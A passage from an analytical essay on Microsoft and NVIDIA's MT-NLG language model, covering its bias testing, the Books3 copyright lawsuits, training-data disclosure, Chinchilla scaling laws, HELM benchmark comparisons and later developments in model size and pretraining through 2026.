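Bender and colleagues did not think tests like these could certify a model as safe. They pointed out that automatic scorers make errors and that testers need to know in advance which groups to check. They also noted that the usual categories come from American law, while bias takes different forms in different cultures. Models can also be more biased against people who belong to two marginalized groups than the bias against each group would suggest. A test also needs a definition of acceptable language, and people disagree about what is acceptable. For example, men and women differ significantly in what they consider sexual harassment online.

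MT-NLG's tests have several of these gaps. The tests cover two genders and three ethnic groups but leave out disability, although earlier researchers had found that BERT associated disabled people with negative words. The prompts included "The Black man" and "The Black woman", so the developers could have looked for bias tied to ethnicity and gender together, but they reported one result for each ethnicity. These gaps don't weaken the developers' verdict, because a test that misses some kinds of bias can still prove that a model is unfit for use, but they would matter if a later version passed.

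### Reducing bias after training

The usual reply to critics is that developers can correct bias after the main training. Microsoft and NVIDIA tested no corrections in their paper, but they were confident that five methods would work for future models: removing biased text from the data, altering details such as gender in the text, wording prompts carefully, training the finished model further, and adjusting its output.

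In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (2022), Boxin Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used further training to reduce toxicity in models of up to 530 billion parameters. They had each model generate text, then trained it on the least toxic part. This reduced toxicity at every size, though larger models were harder to correct. Before this training, larger models were about as toxic as smaller ones trained on the same data, which counts against the claim that size alone makes output more toxic.

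A major chatbot that produced a list of adjectives like MT-NLG's would cause a scandal today. Developers now train nearly all their chatbots further on human or automated feedback. In the 2025 conference paper *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI gave chatbots the same requests under different users' names and compared the answers. They found that this further training considerably reduced harmful stereotypes.

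However, Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues reported in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, also from 2025, that eight models trained to avoid bias still had many of the common stereotypes. They adapted a psychology test in which the model pairs words with social groups, and found links between race and weapons and between gender and science. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The results support Bender and colleagues on testing, since a model can pass the obvious tests and fail a subtler one. Together with OpenAI's study, they also show that biased training data does not determine how a finished product will behave, a possibility to which the critics of 2021 gave little attention.

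### Books3 in court

Books3, which supplied 14.3% of MT-NLG's training text, is a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Shawn Presser, an independent developer, made it in 2020 from a copy of Bibliotik, a site for sharing pirated ebooks, because he wanted others to have training data as good as OpenAI's. EleutherAI added it to the Pile and named Bibliotik as the source. Microsoft and NVIDIA then chose Books3 as one of the parts of the Pile they considered highest in quality. Their description of the training data gives its size and its share of the training text but does not discuss its origin.

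The plaintiffs in the first Books3 lawsuit to name Microsoft overlooked MT-NLG. In October 2023, former Arkansas governor Mike Huckabee, four other authors and a nonprofit sued Meta, Bloomberg, Microsoft and EleutherAI in New York. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) accuses Microsoft of training on Books3 but never mentions Megatron. It relies on Microsoft's partnership with Meta on Llama 2, which the plaintiffs believed Meta had trained on Books3 like its predecessor. Much better evidence against Microsoft had been public since early 2022, in the table its own researchers published.

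In June 2025, Kai Bird, Jia Tolentino and other authors sued Microsoft. According to Insurance Journal, they allege that it used nearly 200,000 pirated books to train its "Megatron" model, and they want a court order to stop it and up to $150,000 for each work. Several systems share that name, including Megatron-LM, which is NVIDIA's training software and a family of models built with it, and NeMo Megatron, a later NVIDIA product. MT-NLG is the one that Microsoft helped build and documented as trained on Books3, so it is the most likely target. The suit may also involve other models, since MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*, a legal news page, describes it as covering Microsoft's language models "including Megatron".

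The plaintiffs also cite Microsoft's licensing deal with the publisher HarperCollins as evidence that the company knew it needed permission, according to The Romance Studio's *Authors Take Microsoft to Court Over Alleged AI Copyright Violations*. The deal is weaker evidence than the table, because Microsoft made it after training MT-NLG, and a company may buy a license to avoid a dispute without believing that the law requires one.

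At the end of August 2026, the case was still before Judge Sidney Stein in New York, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Ltgn v. AI cs in United States* (2026). Seven of the writers, including Bird, are also plaintiffs in a separate, earlier class action against OpenAI and Microsoft over OpenAI's models, according to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* in that case. In a September 2026 motion in the OpenAI litigation, Microsoft (2026) disputed the claim that, by investing billions of dollars and building the supercomputer, it shares responsibility for OpenAI's copying.

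NVIDIA faces its own suits over NeMo Megatron. In May 2026, a California judge let authors go ahead with claims about Megatron 345M, a model with less than a thousandth of MT-NLG's parameters, as Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors’ AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026) reported. He also refused to dismiss claims about "unidentified models", which could allow the authors to add other models to the case.

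### Whether disclosure led to the lawsuits

Plaintiffs use what developers publish about their training data. The lawyers suing NVIDIA write in Saveri Law Firm's *NVIDIA Large Language Model Litigation* that the company "has admitted" infringing copyright. They infer this from its statement that it used the Pile and from a notice that Books3 had been taken offline over reported infringement. Two authors sued Apple in September 2025 after it disclosed using RedPajama, a dataset that included Books3, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Hit With Copyright Class Action Over Pirated Books Dataset* (2025). A company lawyer who read these cases would probably advise against publishing a table like MT-NLG's.

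But disclosure mainly makes the copying easier to prove, and a court can also force a developer to hand over its records. In the authors' case against Anthropic, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) reports that one of the company's founders downloaded 196,640 books from Books3 in early 2021. Anthropic later settled with authors and publishers for $1.5 billion, although the court-approved class covered books from two other pirate libraries. Early disclosure might even help Microsoft, because American copyright owners generally have three years to sue, which many courts count from when the owner should have discovered the infringement. The authors suing Microsoft filed their case more than three years after the table appeared.

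The law on training itself remains unsettled. *AI Copyright* (Contreras, 2026), a law professor's presentation, summarizes three American rulings as of July 2026. The judge in the Anthropic case considered it fair use to train a language model but not to keep a library of pirated books. A judge in a case against Meta thought that training would usually not be fair use, but ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had argued their case badly. A third judge rejected a fair use defense for a legal research tool, and that case is on appeal. If other courts follow the Anthropic ruling, how Microsoft obtained Books3 could matter more than the use of Books3 in training.

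### What developers disclose now

Developers have generally become less open since MT-NLG. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers changed the questions and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

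Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers that release a new general-purpose model there to publish a summary of its training content. Developers with older models on the market have until August 2027. In its template for the summary, the European Commission asks developers to name large public datasets and the web domains from which they took the most text. They can give the total amount of text in very broad ranges, and they don't have to state how much weight each dataset had in training, which Microsoft and NVIDIA did state for MT-NLG.

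## Comparisons of larger and smaller models

Microsoft and NVIDIA also published MT-NLG's test scores. Using these scores and the model's parameter and token counts, other researchers could check whether a smaller model trained with the same amount of compute could have done as well.

### The case for size

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), made the most influential argument for scale in a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson". He reviewed decades of work on chess, Go, speech and vision, and concluded that researchers who wrote human knowledge into their programs kept losing to those who used simple methods and more computation. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) quotes his claim that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His reason was that computation keeps getting cheaper. The essay is about computation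 in general, and Allaway (2026) notes in the lecture *Sustainability* that Sutton later said language models were not the way to artificial general intelligence.

In January 2020, a month before Microsoft announced T-NLG, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* how a model's loss changed with its parameters, training data and computation. Loss is higher the worse the model predicts unseen text. It followed a power law, which researchers call a scaling law: each tenfold increase in one of these factors cut loss by a fixed proportion, as long as the others were not limiting. The results also implied that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

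MT-NLG's developers favored model size over training text even more than Kaplan and colleagues' scaling rule advised. Their model took about 2.7 times as much training computation as GPT-3. For that increase, the rule would have given about 365 billion parameters and 390 billion tokens, starting from GPT-3's proportions. The developers chose 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens, which is less text than GPT-3 was trained on. In its announcement, Microsoft presented the smaller amount of text as a strength, "showing the ability of larger models to learn even faster". Kaplan and colleagues had found that larger models learn more from each token. But larger models also need more computation to process each token, and Microsoft did not weigh that against the faster learning there.

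### What tripling GPT-3's size bought

Microsoft and NVIDIA compared MT-NLG with GPT-3 and with the best specialized models, each trained by other researchers for a single task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The prompts for GPT-3 and MT-NLG included several worked examples.

| Test | Task | GPT-3 | MT-NLG | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 86.4 | 87.2 | – |
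| PiQA | Choose the better way to do an everyday task | 82.3 | 83.2 | 90.1 |
| Winogrande | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 77.7 | 78.9 | 91.3 |
| HellaSwag | Choose what happens next | 79.3 | 82.4 | 93.9 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no from a paragraph | 77.5 | 84.8 | 91.4 |
| RACE-h | Answer questions from English exams | 46.8 | 47.9 | 91.4 |
| ANLI, round 2 | Judge whether one statement follows from another | 34.0 | 39.6 | 51.4 |

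On four of the seven tests, MT-NLG's gain over GPT-3 is about one point. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind HELM, found that changing the worked examples in a prompt typically moved a model's accuracy by up to three points, so a one-point gain on a single test means little. The overall pattern is more convincing, because MT-NLG beat GPT-3 on all seven tests, whether the prompt had several worked examples, one or none, and made a third fewer errors on BoolQ.

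The specialized models were far smaller than MT-NLG but outscored it on every test. The gap on RACE-h is misleading, though, because much of it may come from the wording of the prompt. DeepMind's Gopher, about half the size of MT-NLG, scored 71.6 on the same test with a differently worded prompt. The specialized models were also trained on large sets of labeled answers, which a general model is supposed to make unnecessary. Even so, a company with one task and enough labeled data had no reason to use MT-NLG.

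### The Chinchilla experiment

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, re-examined how to divide a given amount of computation between parameters and training tokens. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens to find the split that gave the lowest loss.

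They analyzed the results in three ways. In one, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which size did best at each level of computation. In another, they fixed nine computing budgets and varied the model's size within each. Very small models did badly because they had too few parameters, and very large ones because the budget ran out before they had seen enough text. The best size lay at the bottom of the valley between them. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the runs:

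L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other values come from the fit. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of text grows. Enlarging the model alone is flawed because it does not reduce the third term.

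All three methods showed that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. With ten times the computation, the model and the amount of training text should each be about 3.2 times as large.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's team partly to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to a model's parameters. Developers lower it on a schedule during training. Kaplan's team used one schedule for all their models and measured losses partway through, which made training on less text look worse than it would have with a schedule of the right length. This distorted their estimate of how fast the amount of training text should grow with model size. Many of their models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

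Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new rule by training Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion instead of 280 billion) and over four times as much text (1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion). Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four.

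They also compared it with MT-NLG, using the scores that Microsoft and NVIDIA had published for prompts without worked examples:

| Test | Chinchilla (70 billion) | Gopher (280 billion) | MT-NLG (530 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 77.4 | 74.5 | 76.6 |
| HellaSwag | 80.8 | 79.2 | 80.2 |
| PiQA | 81.8 | 81.8 | 82.0 |
| Winogrande | 74.9 | 70.1 | 73.0 |
| BoolQ | 83.7 | 79.3 | 78.2 |

The paper's summary says that Chinchilla "uniformly and significantly" outperforms MT-NLG and other larger models. That overstates its lead over MT-NLG, since Chinchilla scored lower on PiQA and led by less than a point on two other tests. The two models were also trained on different text, so the comparison with Gopher is the better experiment. But even a tie would have damaged the case for MT-NLG's size, because Chinchilla used about a third less training computation and needs roughly an eighth as much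 to generate each token.

### The same calculation for MT-NLG

Chinchilla's proportions work out at about 20 tokens per parameter. MT-NLG had 270 billion tokens for 530 billion parameters, or about 0.5. Its training computation was

C = 6 × 530 billion × 270 billion ≈ 8.6 × 10²³ operations.

If D = 20N, then C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². Solving for N gives √(C/120), or about 85 billion parameters, and 20 times that is 1.7 trillion tokens. By this rule, MT-NLG was six times too large for the computation used to train it, and it was trained on a sixth of the text recommended for that much computation. A model of its size would have been the right choice only with far more text and computation. For 520 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues estimate 11 trillion tokens and 40 times MT-NLG's computation.

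By the same calculation, T-NLG, Microsoft's first record holder, was only moderately oversized. It had about nine training tokens per parameter, and its compute budget would have suited a model of roughly 12 billion parameters instead of 17 billion.

The factor of 20 is a rule of thumb from one laboratory's data, but *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) reports that it is also close to the best ratio for models trained on the Pile, the source of most of MT-NLG's datasets.

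The Chinchilla results refute both the idea that adding parameters is worthwhile in itself and Microsoft's view that the low token count was a good sign. They don't support training with less compute, because the same formula predicts a lower loss when parameters and training text both increase.

Training smaller models on more data also makes that data harder to document. Gebru argued that a model's size includes its training data, and by that measure Chinchilla is five times as large as MT-NLG. The 1.7 trillion tokens in the worked example are five times MT-NLG's entire collection. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that larger datasets contain more toxic language and private information even if the proportion stays the same, and wrote that this makes inspection "all the more important".

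### HELM's comparison of 30 models

Liang and colleagues, who had not built MT-NLG, tested it in HELM, where they gave 30 models from 12 organizations the same 16 main tasks with the same prompts. They listed MT-NLG as "TNLG v2 (530B)" and included a version with 6.7 billion parameters.

The large version of MT-NLG came second in accuracy. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first, and an Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters, a tenth of MT-NLG's size, came third. Unlike MT-NLG, both had undergone instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. Liang and colleagues concluded that scaling up might be an inefficient way to improve accuracy compared with training on human feedback.

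MT-NLG and the Anthropic model had similar scores on most tasks, but MT-NLG was much better at recalling facts. It scored 38.5% against the Anthropic model's 28.7% on questions that people had typed into Google, and 34.3% against 22.3% on a test of facts from Wikidata. A larger network can apparently store more facts. However, MT-NLG's accuracy on questions about stories fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the testers introduced changes such as typing errors.

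Within each family of models, the larger version was always more accurate, but the number of parameters was a poor predictor of accuracy across families. All ten of the most accurate models had at least 50 billion parameters, but two of the largest, with 176 and 178 billion, were at the bottom of that group, while two with about 52 billion were in the top five. Microsoft and its critics could therefore both cite good evidence. Enlarging a model without changing anything else usually improves it, but a rival may get the same improvement more cheaply by changing something else.

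HELM also provides evidence on whether larger models are more biased or toxic. On the main tasks, both bias and toxicity were low and varied little between models. A separate test, BBQ, asks questions about social groups, and some of the questions don't give enough information for an answer. On those questions, only the three most accurate models, text-davinci-002, MT-NLG and T0++, leaned toward common social stereotypes. The other models scored below 40% on the test, where guessing gives about 33%, so they may have understood too little of the questions to show a consistent prejudice. Because T0++ has only 11 billion parameters, the results link this kind of bias to ability more than to size. T0++, one of the smaller models, was also the most toxic in direct comparisons.

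### Small models and better data

Microsoft later built some of the best-known small models. Its *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as MT-NLG. Phi-3-mini scored 69% on MMLU, slightly above Chinchilla. Microsoft trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens of heavily filtered web pages and text generated by other language models. By the usual estimate, based on parameters and training tokens, this took less than a tenth of the computation used to train MT-NLG.

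Phi is good evidence for selecting data carefully, as Bender and colleagues had recommended, but weak evidence against large models, because larger models generated some of its training data. Microsoft also reported that Phi-3-mini lacked the capacity to store much factual knowledge, which is consistent with HELM's result.

Other developers have moved in the same direction. *Small models, big threats* (2026) reports that the number of parameters needed for a given score on an open leaderboard has fallen over time, but warns that a high score does not make a model useful. Many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. That is more than ten times as many tokens per parameter as Chinchilla, and 55 times as many tokens in total as MT-NLG.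 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 is the best ratio only for minimizing loss at a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users can save money by training a smaller model for longer, because it costs less to run.

The quality of the training text matters as well as the amount. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined training methods and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025 and measured how much computation each improvement saved. They estimated that better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12 and better models by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used about 86,000 times less computation than MT-NLG, and they tested the trained models on fairly easy questions, so the ratio may not hold for big models.

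### The case against "bigger is better"

In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024) argue more broadly against the pursuit of scale. They accept that size has helped language models but object to making it the default for the whole field.

Their evidence includes plots of performance against size for six kinds of task, among them outlining organs in medical images, detecting objects and analyzing text. The curves flatten after a certain point, and models of similar size differ as much in performance as models of different sizes do. For data in tables, which is what most businesses have, methods based on decision trees predict better than neural networks and run faster. A well-known study of hospital records reported good results from deep learning, but its appendices showed that logistic regression, which is much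 older and simpler, did equally well. A robot that can serve dishes uses a vision network with 11 million parameters.

These examples are convincing for the tasks they cover, but most of those tasks are narrow, with a clear measure of success and suitable data. The argument for a large language model is that it can attempt tasks for which nobody has collected data. The flattening curves are weaker evidence because they mix models that differ in much more than size, and scores near the maximum may level off only because the test has become too easy. HELM's comparisons within model families avoid the first problem, and in those comparisons performance kept improving with size.

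Varoquaux and colleagues also dispute Sutton's explanation. They argue that AI has advanced because companies spend more on computation, and that falling prices have mattered less than he thought. Epoch AI's figures for MT-NLG and Grok 4 support this view, since spending grew far more than the price of computation fell. This corrects Sutton's account of the economics but doesn't affect his claim that methods able to use more computation are more successful.

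*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) draws a reasonable policy from the paper, which is to compare every large model with a simpler one and neither scale by default nor discourage scaling in every case.

### Results from 2026

Bender and colleagues had warned that language models were drawing researchers away from more promising work. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and released it on November 20, 2026. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Research that leads to such a result is not a dead end, but no proof can settle the rest of the warning, because the researchers and money might have done a great deal for neglected languages.

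Two days later, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of successive models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%. Small reductions in loss can evidently accompany large changes in what a model can do, which weakens arguments that equate diminishing returns in loss with diminishing returns in capability.

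The record is also evidence against the view that pretraining had stopped improving, as Raschka (2026) argued in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of the evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead.

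The steep fall does not mean that the laws were wrong or that size has become more valuable. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests more simply that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the fall is catching up and may not last. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) predicted that diminishing returns to computation would let models with small budgets approach the best ones. A burst of improvement from better methods is compatible with this, because the prediction concerns only returns to computation.

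Much of the recent progress also came after pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), who co-led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that openly available reasoning models with the same pretraining loss still improve about half as fast as the best open models overall.

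The dispute over size has therefore separated into one about computation and data and another about the number of parameters. More computation and data have continued to improve models, as Sutton and Kaplan expected and many critics doubted. The number of parameters, which Microsoft put in the headline of both announcements, proved to be one of several factors, and MT-NLG had too many parameters.

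### What is left of the claim about meaning

Bender and colleagues also claimed that a model trained only on the form of language has no access to meaning. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not directly refute this, because Claude's training included reinforcement learning and so was not limited to the form of text. Lean also checks a proof by applying formal rules to symbols, so the result is valid whether or not the system that wrote it understood anything. A defender of the claim could add that a model trained on form alone should be most capable in mathematics.

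This defense makes the claim much less useful. In 2021, the claim supported a prediction that higher scores would bring researchers no closer to machines that understand language. The evidence was that models had passed tests by exploiting accidental cues. A model could not exploit such cues to prove a conjecture that had been open for 167 years. If a system can find such a proof without access to meaning, then the lack of that access is a poor guide to what a system can do, and "haphazardly stitching together" poorly describes how it works.

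The claim is still useful as a warning to readers. Most of what people ask a language model for cannot be checked line by line the way a valid proof can, and a fluent sentence about a patient or a court case is not evidence that anyone has examined the patient or read the case.
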